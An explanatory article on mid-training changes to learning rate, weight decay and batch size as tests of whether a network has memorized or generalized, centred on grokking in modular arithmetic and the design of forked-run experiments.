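# Changing learning rate, weight decay or batch size during training to test what a neural network has learned

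## What are memorized and general solutions, and what do the three settings control?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of training examples. What people usually want, though, is good answers on examples outside that set. A network can match every training example and still do badly on new ones. Some researchers have tried to find out which kind of fit a network has by changing one setting of the training procedure partway through a run and watching what follows. The settings are usually the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. ("Mid-training" here always means partway through a run. Developers of language models use the same word for a separate stage of their work, between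 the first bulk training and the final tuning.)

Addition on a clock face is one of the simplest tasks that a network can either memorize or learn to solve in general. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 plus 20 is 7, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of these pairs (about 3,830) and kept the rest for testing. A lookup table with 3,830 entries would get every training pair right but could only guess on new pairs, and would be right about once in 113 tries. A network that really adds would get all the pairs right, including the new ones. Since both would have 100% training accuracy, they can only be distinguished by their accuracy on the held-out pairs.

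A **memorized solution** is a set of weights that fits the training examples individually and does poorly on unseen ones. A **general solution** fits the training examples through a rule that also works on unseen ones. The held-out pairs are unseen only in a limited sense, because they come from the same table as the training pairs. The same weights can implement both solutions at once, so a network's reliance on either is a matter of degree.

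The rule need not resemble the one children learn. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network turns each number into angles, combines the angles using the trigonometric identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), and scores each candidate answer c by adding terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for five values of k. For any pair a and b, every term peaks when c is the correct sum. To check this, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, and its loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) fell by 70%. When they instead removed the directions that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. Few tasks let researchers see so directly what a network computes, which is a large part of why this toy problem is so popular.

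### The update rules

Write w for the weights, η for the learning rate and λ for the weight decay. The gradient g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, averaged over a batch of B training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, repeats one step, given here in the form that D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, use:

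w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The first term shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. The second moves the weights downhill on the loss.

Most of the grokking experiments use AdamW instead, a method that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run, the step is:

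m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/(√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels the overall size of the gradient, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far per step as one with consistently large ones. The method was designed to keep the shrinking term outside this division. Under SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, with a rescaled coefficient. Under Adam, the version without separate decay, the penalty's gradient is also divided by √v, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others.

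The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights, and it also scales weight decay. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the standard implementation, the decay per step is η times λ, and recent theory such as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) follows the same convention. Cutting the learning rate tenfold partway through a run therefore cuts the decay tenfold too, unless λ is raised tenfold to compensate. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, but a schedule that changed the rate during training still scaled both the gradient step and the decay.

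Weight decay λ sets how fast a weight shrinks when it receives no gradient. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values in Nanda and colleagues' run, such a weight keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. It halves in about 693 steps, and after 10,000 steps less than a ten-thousandth of it is left. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) describe the current weights as a weighted average of recent updates, reaching back roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 1,000 here. Language-model training typically uses a weaker λ = 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025), which would lengthen the half-life to about 6,930 steps at the same learning rate.

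Weight decay does not by itself prevent memorization, because the gradient pushes back up the weights that the loss depends on. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers for many passes over small datasets, and weight decay improved the classifiers' test error but did not stop them from reaching zero training error.

### Batch size and gradient noise

The average gradient over a batch is an estimate of the average over the whole training set, and the error in that estimate is the gradient noise. Its typical size is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*), so halving the noise takes a batch four times as large. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set in every batch, so their training had no sampling noise. In their set-up, the batch size can only be reduced, which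 adds noise.

The learning rate also affects how much of the noise reaches the weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) treats SGD as a continuous process with random kicks and derives a noise scale for their strength, η(N/B − 1), where N is the size of the training set. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 1, batches of 30 give a noise scale of about 32 and full batches give zero. When the batch is a small part of the data, the noise scale is roughly ηN/B, so doubling the batch size reduces it about as much as halving the learning rate. The two changes are still different experiments, because halving the learning rate also shortens every step and, in the PyTorch form, weakens the weight decay.

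Batch size has a different effect under Adam. In Malladi and colleagues' analysis, when noise dominates the gradient, a larger batch leaves the random part of each step about the same size, because Adam divides by √v, which scales with the noise. The consistent part grows with √B. To keep training on the same course with a batch k times as large, the learning rate must therefore be multiplied by √k, rather than by k as with SGD. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) expresses the same rule as a variance that scales with η²/B.

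*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that the square-root rule is only a local approximation. One reason, which matters for changes partway through a run, is that the average v adapts slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, PyTorch's default, v needs about 1,000 steps to catch up with an abrupt change in noise, and until then the steps are the wrong size for the new batch. A larger batch also means fewer steps per pass through the data, and so less weight decay per pass. An experimenter who changes the batch size therefore has to choose whether to hold the number of steps or the number of passes fixed.

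### Weight norm, effective learning rate and sharpness

The **weight norm** ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. A small norm does not always mean a simple function, because many networks contain normalization layers, which divide signals by their own spread. Doubling the weights that feed such a layer leaves the output unchanged. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) analyzes what weight decay does in that case. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, so an SGD step is half as long and changes the weights by a quarter as much in proportion to their size. How fast the network's function changes therefore depends on η/‖w‖², the **effective learning rate** for SGD. Adam removes the size of the gradient from the step, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖. If weight decay halves the norm, the effective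 learning rate quadruples under SGD and doubles under Adam, even though η stays the same.

These formulas are exact only when rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged, as Lyle, Sokar and colleagues note in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). They add that in networks where this condition holds only partly, a larger norm still tends to go with a weaker response to updates. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has no normalization layers, so the effective learning rate is only a rough guide for their run.

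Where the condition does hold, the settings are not fully independent. Wang and Aitchison proved that doubling the starting weights and the learning rate while halving λ and ε gives an AdamW run with exactly the same outputs at every step. The weight norms of the two runs differ by a factor of two throughout, but this difference doesn't affect what the network computes. Networks with the same norm can also perform differently. D'Angelo and colleagues found image classifiers that ended with the same norm and training loss but different test errors.

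**Sharpness** is the largest curvature of the training loss at the current weights, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a one-dimensional bowl with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weight jumps from side to side and lands farther from the bottom each time. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness of real networks tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near it, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

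Cohen and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming flatter solutions generalize better. Scale is again part of the problem, because rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the function. Newer work, such as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), uses measures of sharpness that adjust for the size of the weights. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) used one of these measures on a standard set of small photographs and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 between sharpness and the gap between training and test accuracy. They found this within each training method at a fixed learning rate, but not across methods or when the learning rate declined over the run. Sharpness therefore seems to be weak evidence of which solution a network has learned.

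### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the name **grokking** to generalization that appears long after a network has fit its training data. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of all pairs for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

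That run is an extreme case, which Power and colleagues trained using Adam without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their experiments used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the same settings as the clock-arithmetic case above. In the clock-arithmetic case, the network fits its training pairs early and generalizes after around 10,000 steps. The **plateau** is the period in between, when training accuracy is at its maximum and test accuracy is still low. The weights keep changing during the plateau even though both accuracies are flat.

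The length of the plateau depends heavily on the amount of training data. When Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using 25 to 30% of the table for training, they found that removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together and there is hardly any plateau. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on images, movie reviews and molecules, but in a somewhat artificial set-up and usually in a milder form.

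A plateau also does not always lead to generalization. On one of Power and colleagues' operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training data, but none generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Partway through training, such a run and one that is about to generalize can both have perfect training accuracy and near-chance test accuracy.

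## When does changing a setting during training count as a causal test?

An experimenter with two such networks could simply wait and see which one generalizes. The alternative is to change a training setting and compare how the two react. An **intervention** is a deliberate change to a training setting with everything else held fixed. Comparing a run that had strong weight decay with a separate run that had weak weight decay usually fails this requirement, because the two runs also started from different random weights and saw the examples in a different order. The usual remedy is to split a single run in two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls this a forked-run experiment:

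1. Train a network to some step and save its full state.
2. Load that state into two copies and continue training both. Each continued run is a **branch**.
3. Change one setting in one branch and leave the other branch alone.
4. Give both branches the same examples in the same order, for the same number of steps.
5. Compare them, then repeat the procedure from other random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the data order.

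The full state includes more than the weights. AdamW's next step also depends on its running averages m and v, so a copy with the right weights but empty averages would immediately diverge from the original run. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists other things that carry a run's history forward, including the random-number generator's state, the order of the data and the running statistics that some normalization layers keep.

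Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, ran the unchanged branch twice from each of three checkpoints (saved states) and required the weights, optimizer state and outputs to match to the last bit. Matching accuracy would not have been enough, since two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy. Truong compared the changed and unchanged branches by test loss, because accuracy was too coarse for that as well. After 500 steps, 61% of the checkpoints still had test accuracy below 1% and another 14% were above 99%, so most pairs would have shown no difference in accuracy.

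Interventions also differ in how long they last. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) permanently switched off weight decay partway through the training of image classifiers. After a permanent change, the two branches finish under different settings. A **pulse** changes a setting for a fixed number of steps and then restores the old value. Both branches then finish under the same settings, so any remaining gap is a lasting effect of the pulse. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) used weight-decay pulses of 500 epochs (passes through the training data).

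A **clamp** holds a quantity at a chosen value for the rest of training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) clamped the weight norm by rescaling all the weights after every step. When they instead rescaled the weights only once, training soon undid the change, and it had little effect on when the networks generalized. A weak response to a one-time rescaling therefore doesn't show that the norm is unimportant.

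### Three questions about a trained network

Someone who changes a setting during training may want to know what the network computes now, what further training will do to it, or what caused it to reach its solution. In an invented example, a clock-arithmetic network is on its plateau at step 5,000. The experimenter splits the run into two branches and doubles the weight decay in one. That branch generalizes at step 7,000, while the unchanged branch generalizes at step 10,000. If the result holds over several seeds, it directly answers the question about further training, because it shows that doubling the weight decay from this state makes the network generalize about 3,000 steps sooner.

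The same design can show what caused a finished network's solution, but only if the branch starts before the solution forms. To test whether weight decay caused the general solution a network has at step 10,000, the experimenter could go back to step 1,000, remove weight decay and see whether the general solution still appears. Removing weight decay at step 10,000 would only test whether the solution lasts without it.

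It is harder to tell what the network computed at step 5,000, because two explanations predict the same result. The network may already have contained part of the general rule, and stronger decay may have removed the memorized part. Or it may have contained none of the rule and learned it between steps 5,000 and 7,000.

The weights can change a lot in that time. In Truong and colleagues' networks, the typical starting size of a weight in a layer with 256 inputs is about 0.06. Adam moves a weight with a consistent gradient by about η per step, so at η = 0.001 it moves the weight that far in about 60 steps. Measuring the response sooner would leave less time for the weights to change, but also less time for a response to appear.

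Two networks that look alike on measurements of their present state may still react differently to the same change in training. Truong took fifteen measurements of each checkpoint's weights, internal signals and gradients. Within a run, these helped predict how the checkpoint would respond to a weight-decay pulse, beyond what the weight norm and losses already predicted. He then used them to try to match each checkpoint with one from a different run that would respond in the same way. Adding the measurements appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30 of 100 control versions, in which he had shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well. A network's response can also differ from what its current outputs suggest. On one of Lin and Wang's tasks, networks responded to pulses in a regular pattern long before any trace of the rule was detectable in their outputs.

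### Tests on the frozen network

Tests that leave a network's weights alone, or change them only for the length of the test, are better suited to questions about what the network computes now. The simplest of these tests is accuracy on held-out data, but on a plateau it can miss a general rule if the memorized part still has a stronger effect on the output. Ablation, which removes a component and measures what the network loses, can detect such a rule, as when Nanda and colleagues removed five frequencies. But the experimenter has to know what to remove, and few tasks have a solution as well understood as modular addition.

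In label corruption, the experimenter gives wrong labels to a random sample of the training examples before training, then checks how the trained network answers them. Suppose the task is addition modulo 113 and the network has learned that 100 plus 20 is 61. It must have stored that answer, because the rule gives 7. This is about as direct as evidence of memorization gets, but only for the corrupted examples, since the network could store those and use the rule for the rest. The wrong labels also change the training problem, so the result may not hold for a network trained on clean data.

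Ablation is a causal test, since it changes part of the network and measures the effect on the output. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models acquire syntax, points out that most causal tests of claims about how a network works are of this kind, and that interventions on training are rare.

### When a response is diagnostic

A network's response to a changed setting can help show whether its solution is memorized or general only if the two kinds of solution respond differently. A response that general solutions reliably show is weak evidence if memorized solutions show it almost as often. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after an increase in weight decay, the training loss jumps in 90% of networks with a general solution and 80% of networks with a memorized one. An experimenter who starts at even odds and sees the jump should multiply the odds by 90/80. That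 gives odds of 9 to 8 in favour of a general solution, which raises its probability only from 50% to 53%.

If only 10% of memorizing networks showed the jump, seeing it would make the odds 9 to 1 in favour of a general network. In the original example, the absence of a jump would be more informative than its presence, because it would occur in 10% of general networks and 20% of memorizing ones, making the odds 2 to 1 in favour of memorization.

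To estimate these percentages, the experimenter has to sort a collection of networks into the two kinds using some other test, such as held-out accuracy, and measure how often each kind responds. The rates may be wrong for a different architecture or task. Golatkar and colleagues, Lin and Wang, Truong, and Truong and colleagues all measured the response on held-out data, so anyone who can repeat their measurements could also test the network's current generalization directly. Their experiments are more useful for finding out what training does than for testing whether a network currently generalizes.

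### Other explanations for a difference

A clean branching experiment shows that changing the setting made a difference, but not how. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a study of grokking, the intervention mixed a network's internal signals across the examples in a batch, and the network took longer to generalize. The mixing may also have altered the gradients and AdamW's running averages, either of which could explain the delay, so the paper calls its evidence "interventional" rather than "causal". Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size raises the same problem because each affects several things at once.

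After a setting changes, the optimizer's running averages of the gradient (m) and squared gradient (v) still reflect the old setting, m for a few steps and the slower v for hundreds. Resetting the averages to zero at the branch point can instead make the first update too large. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and if the step count carries over, the first update has m = 0.1g and √v ≈ 0.032|g|, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate. The control is to treat the averages the same way in both branches. If the experimenter resets them, a third branch with the reset but no change of setting shows how much effect the reset has by itself.

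The effective learning rate is harder to hold fixed. Stronger weight decay can raise it by shrinking the norm, so an apparent effect of weight decay could come from faster learning. One control is to vary both the norm and the learning rate, as Truong and colleagues did by crossing four clamped norms with four learning rates. This let them see the effect of each while the other stayed the same. When an experiment changes the learning rate, the matching control is a branch that also adjusts λ to keep the decay per step unchanged.

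The total amount of regularization can also differ between branches. A run that loses its weight decay at epoch 50 has had less of it than one that loses it at epoch 100, so comparing them mixes the effect of timing with the effect of amount. Golatkar and colleagues therefore also applied weight decay in 50-epoch windows that started at different points. These windows had equal lengths but applied different amounts of decay, because the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch and weight decay acts in proportion to the learning rate. A window starting at epoch 100 would therefore apply only about a twentieth as much decay as one starting at epoch 0. A stricter control would match the sum of ηλ (learning rate times weight decay coefficient) over each window. A constant learning rate would do this automatically, but their network did not converge when they tried one.

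If training stops too early, delayed generalization looks like a failure to generalize. Truong and colleagues held the weight norm 30% above the value at which their networks normally generalize. At their standard learning rate, none of the 16 runs had generalized by step 20,000, and in an earlier report they had concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. By step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 had generalized. The control is to train for longer and to report runs that still fail as "not within 30,000 steps" rather than "never". For a similar reason, Golatkar and colleagues added 50 epochs to the runs in which they intervened latest.

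Selecting seeds can also mislead. Lin and Wang needed runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise in test accuracy. On their main task, 177 of 1,000 runs ended with test accuracy of at least 95%, and 105 met all the criteria. They used the first 30 of these in seed order, so they did not choose runs by their response to the pulses. On another task, they used seeds 1 to 16 without selection. These choices are a reasonable defence of their findings about runs that generalize. They do not show how the 823 runs that ended below 95% respond, which we would need to know for a diagnostic test.

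### Ordinary divergence between runs

Two branches can end up far apart even when neither has a changed setting. To measure how far, researchers often use the **loss barrier**, the rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights. For weights w₁ and w₂ and loss L, it is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − [αL(w₁) + (1 − α)L(w₂)]

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. If two networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, which researchers usually take to mean that they lie in the same low-loss region.

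In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when data order stops determining where a network ends up. They trained image classifiers to step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the classification error at 30 points along the line between the two copies' final weights, and called the network stable at step k if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

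Except in a small digit classifier, copies that split at the very start were unstable, and the error at weights between theirs rose to the level of random guessing. Copies ended in the same region if they split after the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Later splits also leave less time for copies to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks, training every copy for a full-length run after the split. The results were indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

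The problem remains even when both branches see the data in the same order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks with identical data order and deterministic computation, and nudged the weights of one copy at a chosen step. Without the nudge, the two copies stayed identical. At the start of training, a nudge of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, or a change to a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier between the copies by the end. The same nudges had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only nudges of about 10% of the initial size produced any barrier.

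Changing a setting early in training also perturbs the network, and that perturbation alone may make two branches diverge. One control is a placebo branch that keeps the old settings but gets a random perturbation of similar size. The settings also affect how sensitive training is to perturbations. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, a batch four times as large made training more stable, while weight decay and Adam made it less stable. Sensitivity does not always decline as training goes on. When they fine-tuned a language model from different pretraining checkpoints, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive on two of the five tasks.

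We can't tell from the barrier which solution a network has learned. There can be no barrier between two networks that have memorized the same data, and a large one between two that have learned general solutions. In Kwok and colleagues' comparison of settings, the image classifiers all reached 88 to 90% test accuracy, whether or not there were barriers between them.

A direct way to deal with divergence is to repeat the branching from the same checkpoint with new data orders. Truong did this three times for each of 114 checkpoints, using the same data order for both branches in a pair. After he removed stable differences between runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response at 500 steps, and the choice of data order accounted for the other 7%. By 2,000 steps the checkpoints' share had fallen to 53%, so a single pair of branches is a poor guide to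 how a checkpoint responds at that point.

Repetition also matters for claims that a change had no effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend running at least five seeds for small and medium-sized experiments, with a separate pair of branches for each seed, and averaging the differences within pairs. To show that a change made no difference, they suggest deciding in advance how small a difference would count as negligible, then testing whether the measured effect lies within that margin. Overlapping error bars are not enough. The answer also depends on the measure. When Golatkar and colleagues removed weight decay late in training, the weight norm changed considerably, but the final test accuracy stayed about the same.

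## Does a general solution need weight decay to form and to last?

A network may need weight decay to move from memorizing its training data to a general solution, and may also need it to keep a general solution once it has one. An experimenter could tell memorized and general solutions apart by switching off weight decay if the two reacted differently. Whether they should react differently depends on what weight decay does during grokking, which researchers disagree about.

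### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue in detail that weight decay drives the change from memorizing to generalizing. They treat a network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A circuit here is any internal mechanism that turns an input into logits, the scores the network uses to pick its answer. The two circuits produce the same logits on the training examples but different logits on other inputs.

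Training continues to change a network after it gets every training answer right. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, keeps falling as the logits grow and the network becomes more confident in those answers. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits from the same weight norm. Growing the more efficient circuit lowers the loss more, and weight decay weakens it less, so it is the stronger circuit when the pressure to grow the logits balances weight decay.

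Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit needs more norm to store each new example, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer and needs no more. With only a few examples, memorizing them probably takes less norm than computing the answers with trigonometry. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size. Above it, weight decay favours the general circuit. For generalization to be delayed, as it is in grokking, the general circuit must also take longer to learn than the memorizing one.

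Their simplest model puts numbers on this. Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the general and memorizing circuits, and P_G and P_M the norms that the circuits need at strength 1. On training examples both circuits put their logit on the right answer, so the training loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to

(w_G^(1/κ) · P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) · P_M)²

where κ plays the part of the number of layers (in a simple κ-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ). In one simulation they set P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent on each strength 2/κ = 5/3.

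Suppose the total strength is 9. If the memorizing circuit supplies all of it, the penalty is 4 × 9^(5/3), or about 156. If the general circuit supplies all of it, the penalty is about 39. The smallest penalty is 32 + 4 = 36, from an 8-to-1 split in favour of the general circuit. All three cases have the same training loss but give different predictions on unseen examples. At the 8-to-1 split, the right answer gets a logit of 8 and one wrong answer gets a logit of 1, so with 113 possible answers, the network gives the right one a probability of about 96%. With the memorizing circuit alone, that probability is about 0.01%.

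A smaller training set would make memorizing more efficient, lowering P_M. If P_M fell to 1, the best split would be even, and if it fell to 0.5, the best split would be 8 to 1 in favour of memorizing. The model favours mixtures here because κ is below 2, though. If κ were 2 or more, the best solution would use only the more efficient circuit.

The weight decay coefficient multiplies the whole penalty, so it doesn't change the best split. It does affect the total strength and how fast training gets there. When the coefficient is zero, there is no penalty, and every split with the same total is equally good. The theory therefore predicts that which solution training settles on depends on whether weight decay is used, but not on how large the coefficient is.

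When Varma and colleagues trained the model by gradient descent, the general circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced most of the memorizing one. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they made the two circuits equally fast to learn, there was no delay. This shows that a general circuit that is more efficient but slower to learn than the memorizing one is enough to produce grokking in a model built to contain both.

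They also measured efficiency in real transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorize. They trained others on large parts of the addition table to get networks with almost nothing but the general rule, and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric terms. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the general ones. But efficiency varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones. A low norm is therefore not a reliable sign of a general solution, even in the task that best fits the theory.

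### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to make two new predictions, and tested both by changing the amount of data. If a network that has generalized continues training on a subset below the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, and the network should return to memorizing. They called this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on a small part of it and tested on the rest. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. Results were similar on most of nine further tasks.

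Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit should have a clear advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs, using ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six runs ended with middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and they suspected that more of the runs would have done so with longer training.

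Semi-grokking is weaker support than ungrokking, because the theory implied only that it could happen. In the semi-grokking runs, one network that started from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 training examples. In the ungrokking runs, networks that had first generalized on the full table ended at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. A general solution can thus persist on less data than it needs to form, and the paper calls the critical size an oversimplified concept for this reason. Similarly, a network might need weight decay to find the rule but not to keep it.

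### Fast fitting, then slow shrinking

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, give a related account without assuming any circuits. They study gradient descent in the limit of very small steps and very small weight decay λ. In the first phase, weight decay is too weak to matter, and the weights move quickly to a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. There are usually many such points, which form a continuous surface. In the second phase, only weight decay still pushes the weights along this surface, and they drift slowly towards a smaller norm over a time proportional to 1/λ.

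Reducing the weight norm leads to a general solution only on tasks where the low-norm solutions are the general ones. A model with two weights and one training example illustrates this. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. If fast fitting ends at (3, −1), weak decay then moves the weights along this line towards (1, 1), the point on it with the smallest norm. On the unseen input (1, 0), the output falls from 3 to about 1. If the true rule is to add the two inputs, the model has gone from wrong to right with no visible change in training loss. If the true rule is instead to double the first input, the correct output is 2, so the output passes the correct value and ends up wrong again.

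The 1/λ prediction fits an experiment that had a different purpose. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer networks by SGD on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with three seeds for each weight decay and up to 400,000 steps. In the results table, the delay is measured from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy, and the last column is the weight decay coefficient multiplied by the delay.

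| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Mean delay in steps | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (did not fit the training data) | – | – |

The product hardly changes over a twentyfold range of weight decay. At λ = 0.00001, the same relation would give a delay of about two million steps, five times the length of the runs, so the failure at that value is weak evidence about whether the networks would have generalized eventually. Doubling λ from its best value stopped the networks from reaching 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps.

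Manir and Rupa also found that five networks of the same width had similar norms per weight when they generalized, with a spread of about 15%, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This fits the idea that weight decay works by lowering the norm, but they used one seed per configuration, and the norm could be low when a network generalizes without being the cause. Truong and colleagues test this more directly by clamping the norm.

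### Grokking with and without weight decay

Several experiments suggest that weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues report that their clock-arithmetic networks do not grok without regularization. They divide training into memorization, the formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorized part. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup, when the general circuit already exists. If they are right, a network without weight decay could contain much of the general rule and still answer new pairs badly.

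Xu (2026) reports the most lopsided result in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*. Across four families of tasks, all 24 runs with a weight decay of 1 generalized, and none of the 24 runs without it did. With weight decay, networks learned to track how deeply nested each position is in a string of parentheses after 600 to 1,400 steps, and to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions after 2,500 to 4,000 steps. Xu does not state how long the runs without decay lasted. For these two tasks, Xu also counts six runs per condition but lists only three seeds, so there may be fewer than 24 independent runs per condition.

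Power and colleagues' best-known run, however, eventually generalized without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that cases like this are the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay but works slowly without it.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments rule out weight decay and falling norms as the main explanation. They trained networks on addition and subtraction modulo 107, partly by having them imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already generalized on the same operations modulo 113. Under Adam without weight decay, these students generalized from as little as 20% of the table while their weight norm kept growing. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks trained on 30% of the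 table did not generalize in 15,000 steps, and those trained on 20% did not generalize in 30,000. The experiment shows that a general solution can have a large and growing norm. It does not show that ordinary training finds such a solution without weight decay, because the teacher guided the students towards the rule.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a cleaner counterexample, using a model simple enough to solve. The network receives one weak input that always reveals the label and many strong inputs that are pure noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, it can use chance correlations in the noise to get most training answers right almost at once. It cannot get the loss to zero that way, because there are fewer noise inputs than examples. Training to reduce the remaining loss slowly increases the weight on the informative input, so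 test accuracy rises late, even without weight decay (λ = 0).

In the same model, weight decay can prevent generalization. The final contribution of the informative input is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative. Here λ is the weight decay, ε is the size of the informative input, and q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise cannot explain, about 0.1 in this case. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves 90% of the full contribution, and a weight decay of 0.001 leaves none. The slow phase comes from a weak signal in this model and from weak decay in the theory of Boursier and colleagues, but the learning curves could look much the same.

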